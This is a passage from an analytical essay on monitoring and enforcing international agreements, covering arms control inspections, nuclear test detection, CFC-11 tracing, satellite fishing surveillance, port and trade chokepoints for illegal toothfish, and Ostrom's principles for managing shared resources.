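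Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its obstruction of inspections as evidence that it was hiding weapons. In 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded, based almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. They knew Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. The United States invaded the next year.

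Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up and avoided war. That seems too strong, since a government that wants a regime gone may not be satisfied by anything inspectors find. The case also fits their model imperfectly, because in the model both states know how dangerous inspections are for the inspected state, whereas American officials were largely unaware of Saddam's fears. Still, Iraq is good evidence for the narrower claim that a state may obstruct inspectors even when it has no weapons to hide.

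### Battleships and silos

Limits without inspectors worked better for navies between the world wars. The Washington Treaty of 1922 and the London Treaty of 1930 capped the great powers' large warships by size, total tonnage and gun calibre, but neither provided for inspections. Governments relied on spies and press reports instead. American officials thought the battleship "easy to count and difficult to hide". The British Admiralty accepted that espionage would miss a ship slightly over the tonnage limit, but expected to hear of any large excess long before it mattered.

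The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly by calling up trained civilians, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections. Inspections were feasible, since Allied supervisors had checked Germany's disarmament after 1919 and even the French admitted that the system had worked. Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had guaranteed France's security under the Locarno treaty of 1925, and inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to honour that guarantee.

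The naval treaties restrained the building of large warships for more than a decade, though spending on other arms continued. They ended when Japan and Germany turned against them. Everyone could see this happening, but observation alone does not keep a country in a treaty.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials privately decided they could not accept inspectors either, because the visits might have revealed details of US warheads. By the time of SALT I, the 1972 agreement on missile launchers, satellites had improved enough for the United States to stop asking for inspections. Satellites could detect launchers but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

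Two changes besides better satellites could also explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that in the early 1960s the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites, so no one could have told them apart even with a perfect photograph. By the end of the decade, the missiles were going into hardened silos and the space rockets were not. The Soviet Union was also well behind in 1964, when a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent, but it had roughly caught up by the early 1970s. All three changes happened within a few years, so this comparison can't show which mattered most.

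SALT I also left out warheads, which satellites could not observe, and both sides went on to fit several to each missile.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing on a nuclear test ban with on-site inspections. Seismometers could detect a large underground explosion from far away but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It had lowered its request from about twenty inspections a year to seven, and the Soviet Union had offered three. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in a joint letter that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

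*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from seismology. If instruments left 50 tremors a year unexplained and one of them was a bomb, three visits to randomly chosen tremors would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. In practice, inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the example suggests that even seven visits would have fallen far short of certainty.

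The Soviet Union objected to having inspectors at all. In July, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three. The American envoy Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

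The two leaders settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. In the model's terms, this was a closed deal, and both countries moved their testing underground.

Monitoring has since improved a great deal. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests, and although it has never entered into force, its organisation had 301 of 321 planned monitoring stations in place by June 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). Some record shock waves in the ground or sound in the sea and air, and others sample the air for radioactive material. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests (Floyd, 2026). In 1963, The Harvard Crimson reported that the US government thought a country could conceal underground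 tests of up to five kilotons, ten times the 500 tonnes Floyd cited.

In 2026, the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, with a seismic magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied it. The network had recorded two very small events that day, twelve seconds apart, but Floyd said they were far too weak for it to identify as a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in other seismic databases at the Chinese test site. The Polish institute PISM (2026) concluded that the dispute is hard to settle objectively without on-site inspections, which the treaty allows only once it is in force.

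A state can also muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled test. This gap in the test ban is tolerable if states gain little from very small tests, but governments disagree about whether that is true.

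### Tracing a banned gas

Outside monitoring has had one of its best results under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which required all its parties to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Governments report their own production, and no international inspectors visit the factories. But the gas leaks out of the foam and stays in the air for about fifty years, long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. Scientists know how fast sunlight destroys it, so they can calculate the world's total emissions from measurements at a few remote stations.

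In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues inferred the increase from atmospheric measurements. The concentration of CFC-11 was still falling, but the decline slowed by about half after 2012. The most likely explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, so the source was in the north, and measurements of air reaching Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

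To find the country, Rigby, Park and colleagues used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blows from a source. They used weather models to calculate where the air in each spike had been. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), they estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest, partly because much of the world is out of range of any suitable station.

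By then the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that 18 Chinese foam companies admitted using the gas, and the Chinese authorities had begun a crackdown. A 2021 follow-up by Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the increase. Park and colleagues found that year that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

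A handful of air samplers detected a violation that official reports had missed, and it largely stopped within two years of the first publication. The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The gas can be detected in the air and lasts there for decades, and the ozone layer could tolerate the five or six years that detection took. The culprits seem to have been private firms breaking Chinese law, so the government could enforce the rule without admitting to any violation of its own. The treaty's trade rules gave it another reason to stay in good standing. A state hiding its own weapons programme would have responded very differently to similar evidence.

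### Fishing vessels on radar

Ships are easier to see than gas, but it is harder to tell whether they are breaking a rule. A 2024 satellite survey by Paolo and colleagues found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, compared with 21 to 30% of transport and energy vessels. The researchers used radar from the European Sentinel-1 satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud, and metal hulls reflect it strongly. They trained neural networks to find ships in two million gigabytes of images and judge which ones were fishing.

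The satellites pass over any one place every few days at best, cover mainly coastal waters and miss most small boats. Radar can't weigh the catch, so this kind of monitoring is poorly suited to enforcing a quota.

A ban on all industrial fishing in a given area suits outside monitoring much better, since a fishing vessel that stays there is very probably breaking the rule. Two studies in *Science* in 2025 used satellite radar to study protected waters. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues) found industrial fishing vessels in almost half of the coastal areas it examined, and about two-thirds of the vessels were not publicly tracked. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues) covered only areas with strict bans and found about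 one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, roughly a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters.

The results differ mainly because many protected areas permit some industrial fishing. The low figure for strict bans is encouraging for people who favour rules that outsiders can check, but it doesn't prove that the bans caused the low density. Governments may have chosen waters that few boats wanted to fish.

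### What outsiders still miss

The approach is weakest where a banned activity is small, fast or similar to something legal. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies by two features: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. A rule needs inspectors if the uses look alike, and those inspectors learn too much if the technology is also in wide use. They call this combination the "dead zone", and it includes cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The only arms agreement they found there was the unverified Biological Weapons Convention. In all eight cases they found of states limiting weapons without any cooperative monitoring, the military versions of the technology were easy to recognise.

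Satellites became harder to limit as their purpose became harder to judge from outside. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons fairly easily, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification there. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet negotiators wanted to include the Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds.

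Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because the difference between a military and a civilian system would be in its code. Limiting computing hardware avoids part of this problem, since satellites may be able to find large data centres. But an image of the roof doesn't show what the chips are doing.

Better sensors will help in some cases and make matters worse in others. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that satellites make agreements easier because states can use them to spy on a country whether or not it has signed anything, so using the same images to check a treaty adds no new danger. When a state has to let in a drone or sensor, however, the risk to it grows with how much the device can record, especially if the other side can use AI to extract further secrets from the data.

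She proposes that the host be able to control what a device collects and verify that the controls work. A fixed camera with a set resolution meets these conditions well, but a human inspector meets them poorly because the host can't control where he looks or check what he remembers. Proving that an advanced sensor collects only the agreed data may require revealing how it works, which its owner may also want to keep secret.

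Even satellites become less useful once the people being watched know what the images can show. In 1979 the United States feared that the Soviet Union had acquired secret details of its reconnaissance satellites, and leaders in Congress questioned whether it could still verify the SALT II agreement. Companies now sell detailed satellite images to anyone. A government can use these to prove a violation in public without exposing its intelligence sources, but a violator can also buy them to check whether its camouflage works.

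## The case for closing ports, markets and supplies

A poacher who evades patrols and satellites still needs a port, a buyer for his catch and fuel for the next trip. Supporters of closing ports, markets and supplies would therefore focus less on watching the open sea and more on checks at these points, which don't require the violator's consent. Jaeyoon Park, a data scientist, points out in Global Fishing Watch's *Study finds global treaty curbing illegal fishing, yet gaps in domestic oversight remain* that a port is often the last place where anyone can clearly link a fish to the vessel that caught it.

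In the deterrence condition, a chokepoint mainly lowers *g*, the gain from cheating. Suppose a boat lands 200 tonnes of fish at $5 a kilogram, for $1 million, after a voyage that cost $700,000. The owner makes $300,000. If buyers pay 20% less for fish without papers, the profit falls to $100,000. If the boat must also sail to a more distant port at an extra cost of $100,000, the owner makes nothing. The owner forgoes the $300,000 on every voyage, even if the boat is never caught, whereas a fine falls only on owners who are caught.

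### The toothfish boom

The best evidence comes from the Patagonian toothfish, which restaurants sell as Chilean sea bass. It lives in deep water around remote islands of the Southern Ocean, and boats catch it on long lines of baited hooks. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members include Australia, France, Britain and Chile, sets the catch limits there.

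Signs of illegal fishing reached CCAMLR in 1993, and by 1996 the problem had spread from the South Atlantic to the Indian Ocean, according to CCAMLR's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world's first catch document scheme*. The illegal, unreported and unregulated catch peaked in 1997 at around 35,000 tonnes, worth over $150 million and four times the licensed quota (Österblom and Bodin, 2012, *Global Cooperation among Diverse Organizations to Reduce Illegal Fishing in the Southern Ocean*). Seabirds also drowned on the hooks, and CCAMLR's scientists warned that several albatross populations would probably collapse.

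These catch figures are rough. Miller (2004), in *Patagonian Toothfish*, explains that CCAMLR identified the illegal vessels it could, assumed that each caught as much per day as the nearest licensed boats, and multiplied that rate by its estimate of their fishing days and voyages. CCAMLR could easily miss a vessel that nobody had seen or reported.

CCAMLR's inspectors could board members' ships at sea but not those of other countries. The country that registers a ship, its *flag state*, has the main duty to police it on the high seas. Some countries register foreigners' ships, often with little supervision, and their flags are called *flags of convenience*. *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* (Agnew, Pearce and colleagues, 2009) reports that the owners of these ships are usually companies in developed countries. CCAMLR members' ships were also involved. Among suspected cases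 from 1995 to 1999 where the flag was known, 40% involved ships registered in Argentina or Chile, both members.

Near the islands, France and Australia could arrest anyone fishing in their own waters, and they seized 18 vessels between 1997 and 1999. But patrols were slow and expensive. In 2003 several countries helped chase the *Viarsa 1* for 7,200 km before catching it. Vessel owners also adapted. The *Volga*, which Australia seized in 2002, belonged to a fleet of at least seven boats that allegedly had its own tanker and received reports of the patrol ship's position. The captain of another seized boat, the *Lena*, suggested that the owners had sacrificed the two oldest vessels to save the rest.

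### A document for every load

In 1999 CCAMLR adopted a catch documentation scheme for toothfish, which started in May 2000. Under the current rules, CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 10-05* (2022), the vessel reports what it caught, where and when. The flag state checks that the vessel had a licence and compares the reported location with its satellite tracking data. If the two agree, it issues a confirmation number. Port officials then certify the landing. Exporters need an export document that carries the number of the original catch document, and re-exporters need another. At the border, customs officers check that the papers account for all the toothfish in the shipment and match the records in a central database. A participating state must refuse any toothfish that arrives without these papers.

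The scheme covers toothfish from any ocean, because a poacher could otherwise claim to have caught the fish just outside CCAMLR's waters. Importers' governments can ask the flag state for tracking data to check such a claim. Countries outside CCAMLR can take part on the same terms as members, which helped keep the scheme within world trade rules. A government that seizes illegal toothfish may sell it with a special document but must try to keep the proceeds from the offenders.

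The scheme had leverage because most buyers were in it. Participating importers, mainly Japan, the United States, the European Community and China, accounted for about 90% of the market, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Trade related measures to combat unregulated fishing*. Toothfish with papers also sold for much more than toothfish without them.

CCAMLR also keeps a list of vessels that it believes have fished illegally. Members may not license a listed vessel to fish in CCAMLR's waters or let their own ships exchange fish with it, and they generally keep it out of their ports. These restrictions lower the vessel's value, which penalises the owner even without an arrest. However, members must agree on each listing, so a government can block the listing of its own ships.

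### What brought the catch down

Illegal catches fell by about 90% or more from their peak, while licensed catches stayed roughly stable. Österblom and Bodin think the likely cause was joint enforcement rather than falling demand.

It is harder to tell how much of the decline the catch documents caused. CCAMLR's estimate had already dropped to 8,500 tonnes for the 1999/2000 season, and the scheme began only near the middle of it. If that figure is right, most of the decline came from earlier arrests, pressure on ports and flag states, and the depletion of the stock around South Africa's islands.

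Trade data suggest that the illegal share of the toothfish trade later fell. The wildlife trade monitoring group TRAFFIC compared the toothfish in world trade with the reported catch and estimated that 21,500 to 33,800 tonnes were illegal in 1999/2000, about half of all trade. Lack (2008) used a similar method in *Continuing CCAMLR's Fight against IUU Fishing for Toothfish* and estimated that the illegal share averaged 17% between 2004 and 2007. This was well above CCAMLR's figure of 10%, but still a large drop after the scheme began.

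The trade method can err in both directions. It can count a fish twice if a country imports it for processing and then re-exports it. It also misses fish that smugglers label as another species, and it counts a catch with forged papers as legal. The documents probably helped a good deal, but patrols and prosecutions were also in use, and nobody has separated the effects. NOAA (2004), the American agency responsible for fisheries, gave much of the credit to its own import controls and to court cases against importers.

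Success also raised the reward for the remaining poachers. As illegal supplies shrank, the price of toothfish rose from about $5 a kilogram in the mid-1990s to about $30 recently. For years, about six vessels still took around 1,500 tonnes annually from the high seas and sold it without proper papers, according to an estimate quoted in World Fishing.

Market controls did not eliminate this last group of vessels. In 2014 the activist group Sea Shepherd began a campaign against them, and Interpol issued notices about them. All have since sunk or been arrested, according to *IUU History* by COLTO, which represents licensed toothfish companies. COLTO estimates that the illegal catch averaged less than 250 tonnes a year from 2016 to 2022, under 1% of the world catch. CCAMLR has published no official estimates since 2011.

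### Weaker flags and other waters

Poachers who stayed in business changed their flags, ports and fishing grounds. For *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (2010), Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues collected public records of 147 suspected incidents at sea involving 72 vessels.

| | 1995–99 | 2000–04 | 2005–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels recorded | 31 | 30 | 26 |
| Leading flags, by share of records | Argentina 24%, Belize 21% | Uruguay 23%, Russia 13% | Togo 38%, Equatorial Guinea 23% |
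| Name changes | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Suspected landings in Mauritius | 69% of 64 | 36% of 28 | only one landing recorded anywhere |

The flag states' average score for government effectiveness, regulation, rule of law and control of corruption also fell steadily over the 15 years. Their score for political stability fell much less, so the owners seem to have wanted a flag state that was weak but not chaotic. Togo and Equatorial Guinea were outside CCAMLR and rarely acted on its complaints.

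As patrols improved around the French and Australian islands, the boats moved south and east into international waters and began using gillnets, which also catch other species. Mauritius and Namibia eventually closed their ports to recorded illegal landings, and the trade shifted towards Asia. Many known offenders arrived in port with empty holds, perhaps because they had transferred their catch to cargo ships at sea.

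These records include only what governments noticed and published, so they overstate the role of well-known vessels. More patrols in the last period also made name changes easier to spot. Even so, the illegal catch fell while vessels were moving and reflagging, which suggests that doing so was expensive. It is less clear how much of the fishing stopped and how much moved to other oceans.

### Inspecting ships in port

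The Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, applies the same idea to all kinds of fish. Each party names the ports that foreign fishing vessels may use. Before arriving, a vessel must ask permission and report its identity, licences and catch. If the port state has sufficient proof that the vessel has fished illegally, it must refuse the vessel entry or admit it only for inspection. An official list of offenders, such as CCAMLR's, can supply that proof.

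Officials may still inspect a vessel after letting it into port, comparing its papers with its gear and catch. If they find clear grounds to suspect illegal fishing, they must refuse to let it land or transfer fish, refuel, take on supplies or go into dry dock, with exceptions for the safety of the ship and crew. They then send their findings to the flag state and other governments concerned, so that the vessel can't just try the next port. The flag state is still mainly responsible for punishing the owner, but the trip may already have lost money.

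*Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (Selig, Wabnitz and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of the agreement's effects so far. It used satellite tracking to compare the behavior of vessels over 300 gross tons that fish on the high seas in the five years before and after the agreement took effect. It estimated each catch from engine power and hours spent fishing. The distance to the nearest port outside the agreement almost doubled between 2016 and 2021. The share of the estimated catch landed in countries inside the agreement doubled, according to Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions' *More scrutiny of domestic fishing fleets at ports could help deter illegal fishing*.

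The longer distance should make cheating more expensive, but it doesn't show that cheating fell. The distance was bound to grow as more countries joined, regardless of how well they inspected ships, and the same is true of some of the increase in landings. The data also leave out vessels that don't broadcast their position, which probably include many of the worst offenders.

Selig and colleagues also found a large gap in the mandatory inspections, which apply only to foreign vessels. Vessels landing in their own flag state made up 66% of port visits in 2021, up from 45% in 2015. An owner can avoid the inspections by registering a ship in the country where it is about to land its catch. Among vessels that had changed flag, those switching to a domestic flag made 30% more visits to ports inside the agreement after it took effect. Some of their owners may have had other reasons to reflag, and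 pandemic restrictions may have pushed more vessels towards their home ports in 2021.

Article 20 of the agreement tries to close this gap by requiring parties to control their own ships at least as effectively as foreign ones. Most parties have neglected this duty, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves* (2026). Foreign vessels made fewer than 3% of the port visits in Pew's sample in 2023, but the sample includes many smaller boats that fish near home and treats the European Union as one country.

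Pew also reports that the risk of illegal fish entering the world's ports fell by 6% between 2017 and 2023, from 2.40 to 2.25 on a scale of 1 to 5. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the score includes whether a country has joined the agreement, so joining lowers the measured risk even if nothing changes at its ports. The part of the score based on countries' own rules and governance fell from 2.30 to 2.12, while the part based on which vessels visited fell only from 2.48 to 2.40. Asia had the highest risk of any region.

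### Trade bans on states

Some regimes go further and penalise the flag state itself. In 1992 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) introduced a document for traded bluefin tuna that showed members which countries' ships were supplying them from outside the quotas. In 1996 ICCAT told its members to stop importing bluefin from three non-members, Belize, Honduras and Panama. Since Japan, by far the largest buyer, was a member, the three countries' ships lost their main market.

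Panama joined in 1998 and ICCAT soon lifted its ban. Honduras and Belize joined later. The threat therefore persuaded outsiders to join, though some of the ships changed flags and ICCAT had to impose further bans on countries such as Cambodia, Bolivia and Georgia. CCAMLR's documents partly avoid this problem because they track each load of fish, whatever flag the ship flies.

Bans on outsiders did not address cheating by ICCAT's own members. ICCAT's scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000 tonnes of bluefin in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean in 2007, roughly double the quota. Member countries' fleets caught much of this.

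The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Without them, an outsider could have kept using cheap CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases, and attracted factories from countries that had banned them, while still benefiting from the ozone protection that the parties paid for. The protocol therefore barred parties from importing CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. The restrictions later covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. An outsider could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was following the protocol's rules.

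The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions helped to make the treaty *self-enforcing*, meaning that no country could gain by leaving it or staying out. No world government was needed to hold countries to it. A much simplified version of the argument shows why numbers matter. Suppose there are 101 equal countries, complying costs each one 4 more than it gains from its own cuts, and losing a trading partner costs 0.1. If *n* of the other 100 countries have joined, an outsider loses trade with those *n*, while a member loses trade with the remaining 100 − *n*. Joining pays when

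0.1n − 0.1(100 − n) > 4

which means that *n* must be more than 70. Below that number, each country does better by staying out. Above it, every new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, until everyone has joined and the ban no longer blocks any trade. If losing a partner cost only 0.03, joining would not pay even for the last outsider.

A treaty has to start with a large enough group of countries. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled gases, had ratified it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

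A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders might not believe the threat. Barrett argued that the parties had good reason to carry it out, because if production had moved abroad, they would have lost the industry and much of the environmental benefit.

The trade rules were only part of the reason for the treaty's success. Rich countries expected to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer that several had already begun to cut back on ozone-depleting chemicals, and industry was developing substitutes. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the change, and Barrett himself considered these payments important. But the trade rules gave a country that took the money less reason to drop out later, because it would also lose its trade.

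### Ways round a chokepoint

The most common way to evade a port inspection is to mix illegal fish with legal fish before reaching port. Fishing boats often transfer their catch at sea to refrigerated cargo ships, which saves fuel and is legal in many fisheries. Le Billon and colleagues cite evidence that vessels suspected of illegal fishing are more likely to visit strict ports after meeting such a ship, presumably because they have already passed on anything suspicious. Bengtsson, Jouffray and colleagues (2024), in *Who owns reefer vessels?*, counted just over 5,000 of these meetings in 2017 and more than 11,000 in 2022.

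They also found only 569 of these cargo ships, of which 65% flew the flag of Russia, Panama or China. The ships are therefore also a chokepoint, and those three governments could do a lot to control it if they were willing.

Toothfish is also easier to control than most fish. It is expensive enough to justify the paperwork, and a few rich countries buy most of it. Cheaper seafood such as squid passes through many more businesses, and common white fish caught illegally are easy to mix with a legal catch. Even with toothfish, Hong Kong and Indonesia had not adopted the catch documents by 2007, and Singapore applied them only in part.

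A large home market is a bigger problem. The world's ten busiest fishing ports are all in China, and Chinese ships made over 99% of the visits to them in 2023. No foreign inspector checks a boat that takes squid from North Korean waters and sells it in China. China has now joined the Port State Measures Agreement, but for such a boat the agreement adds only the neglected duty in Article 20. Other countries could apply trade pressure only by targeting China's other exports, a much more serious step than turning away a ship.

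Some violators hardly depend on foreign trade, or find ways to avoid depending on it. The Soviet whaling fleets worked mainly to meet a state plan, not to supply foreign buyers. The Chinese foam makers that used banned CFC-11 could buy it from illegal producers at home, so border controls did not stop them. Iraq enriched uranium partly with a 1940s method that exporters barely monitored, and made much of the equipment itself.

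A chokepoint is therefore strongest when evading it costs more than the violation is worth. This was true of CFCs for a small country with no factory of its own, and largely true of toothfish once the main importers required documentation. It would be true of advanced AI chips only while outsiders could neither make nor smuggle enough of them. A ban also gives outsiders a reason to build their own factories or find other buyers, so the violator's alternatives change over time.

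Those who control a port, market or supply also need a reason to keep it closed. Licensed toothfish companies wanted the poachers gone, so they helped pay for investigations and passed on what they knew. Countries that had given up CFCs did not want to lose business to those that hadn't. A port that depends on income from foreign boats has the opposite incentive, because turning away a suspicious ship costs it money immediately, while most of the benefit goes to fishers elsewhere.

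## The case for fairness and help over policing

Patrols achieve much more when few people want to cheat. Suppose a hundred boats share a fishing ground and the patrol can board ten in a season. If fifty boats are cheating, at least forty get away with it. If only five are, and the other crews point them out, the patrol can board all five. Supporters of fairness and help therefore focus most on keeping the other ninety-five compliant. They think most actors will follow a rule they helped to make and are able to follow, so little cheating will be left beyond the inspectors' reach.

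### Water theft in Spain

The best evidence for this view comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom 1990) describes communities that had shared a resource for centuries without ruining it, including farmers who share irrigation canals in eastern Spain. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that people who shared a pasture or a fishery would ruin it unless a government took charge or divided it into private property.

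On the canals near Valencia, farmers take water in a fixed order. When the water reaches his farm, a farmer opens the gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. Nobody knows exactly when his turn will come, and a farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next rotation. So farmers work near the canal as their turn approaches, where they can easily see what the people ahead of them are doing. The farmer finishing a turn would like to take longer and the next one would like to start early, but as Ostrom points out, each one's presence stops the other without extra effort.

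The farmers also pay guards, called ditch-riders, to patrol the canals. The official who supervises the guards can lose his job if he shares out the water unfairly, and a weekly court hears complaints in front of the other farmers.

Nearby Castellón had a similar system, and its surviving books of fines record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and 42% involved taking water illegally. The town had about 1,000 households. If the water came round every two weeks, each household had about 25 chances a year to steal. That makes 25,000 chances and about 200 recorded thefts a year, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3%.

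The record is less impressive per household, since 200 thefts is one for every five households each year. Many of the 25,000 chances to steal were probably no temptation, because a farmer has little reason to steal water in a wet week. But the fines were only a few pennies, so we would expect far more theft under the deterrence condition. Ostrom's explanation is that a thief also suffered some humiliation, and that about a third of the farmers dealt with a guard each year, so everyone knew that someone was checking. Heavy fines might have turned the farmers against the guards.

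Ostrom also noticed that lasting systems tend to use *graduated sanctions*, which start small and rise for serious or repeated offences. The town of Mula is a better example of this than Castellón, where even repeat offenders never received a large fine. *Water Theft As Social Insurance* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2019) studies Mula's trials for water theft between 1851 and 1948. The average fine was 5 pesetas, about a day's wage, and the maximum was 25. The thief also had to pay for the water. The judges, who were farmers themselves, fined repeat offenders more than first offenders for the same offence. They were also harsher when the thief was rich or the victim was poor.

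A small first fine can deter theft if later fines are much larger. Suppose that stealing water is worth 6 pesetas to a farmer in an ordinary week and 20 in a drought, after he has paid for the water, and that the guards always catch him. The first fine is 2 pesetas and any later one is 25. If he steals in an ordinary week, he gains 4 pesetas but gives up the 18 he could have gained by stealing for the first time in a later drought. If he thinks there is a one-in-three chance of such a drought, he gives up 6 pesetas on average to gain 4, so he does better to wait. A farmer whose trees are already dying steals, pays 2 pesetas and saves them. The rule is lenient to people in real need, which may be one reason they go on supporting it.

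Graduated sanctions may matter less than Ostrom thought. *Taking sanctioning seriously*, a study of European commons over several centuries, found that commoners used them mainly for immediate threats to the resource. Commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind, which fits the case for letting users make the rules.

### Testing Ostrom's principles

Ostrom had hoped to find specific rules that worked everywhere, but she found none and settled on eight broader *design principles* that long-lasting systems seemed to share. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked these principles against 91 later studies of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, and split three of them in two. For 77 individual cases, they also recorded whether the community had managed its resource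 successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. The table shows how many cases succeeded with and without each principle.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
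| Users' benefits are in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Sanctions are graduated | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
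| Local bodies sit within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The evidence supported all the principles reasonably well, although it was statistically weaker for the last one. Having monitors helped, but the most striking result was that communities whose monitors answered to the users succeeded in 27 of 28 cases. A village guard works for people who lose water when someone steals it, whereas the Soviet whaling inspectors worked for a ministry that gained from every illegal whale.

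The numbers probably overstate the support for the principles. Cox and colleagues relied on what each author had written and left a blank where the description was unclear, so no principle has data from all 77 cases. The features also tend to occur together, and this kind of count can't separate their effects. Sometimes a poor outcome leads people to adopt a feature, as probably happened in one study of 95 Indian forests, where those with guards were in worse condition because villagers had hired guards after the forest declined. Still, most of the studies critical of the principles were theoretical. On a five-point scale of support, the review's empirical studies averaged close to 4 and its theoretical ones 2.3.

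### Why states break treaties

The *managerial school* makes a similar argument about states. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments sign only what suits them reasonably well, and officials then follow the rules by habit, because reconsidering whether to obey takes time and staff. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can prove either this assumption or the opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it benefits them.

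Advocates of help over policing think that most apparent breaches come from ambiguity, lack of capacity or delay. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 km from its border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that was allowed. Capacity matters because many treaties really aim to change what private people do. Any government can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to control power stations and cars, which takes laws, technical staff and money. It also takes years, and in the meantime a country that is making good progress can look like a violator.

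If Chayes and Chayes are right, money, time and clearer rules will often achieve more than punishment. They would also judge a treaty by whether compliance is good enough overall. They compare this standard to the speed limit on American highways, where drivers averaged perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police seemed content with that.

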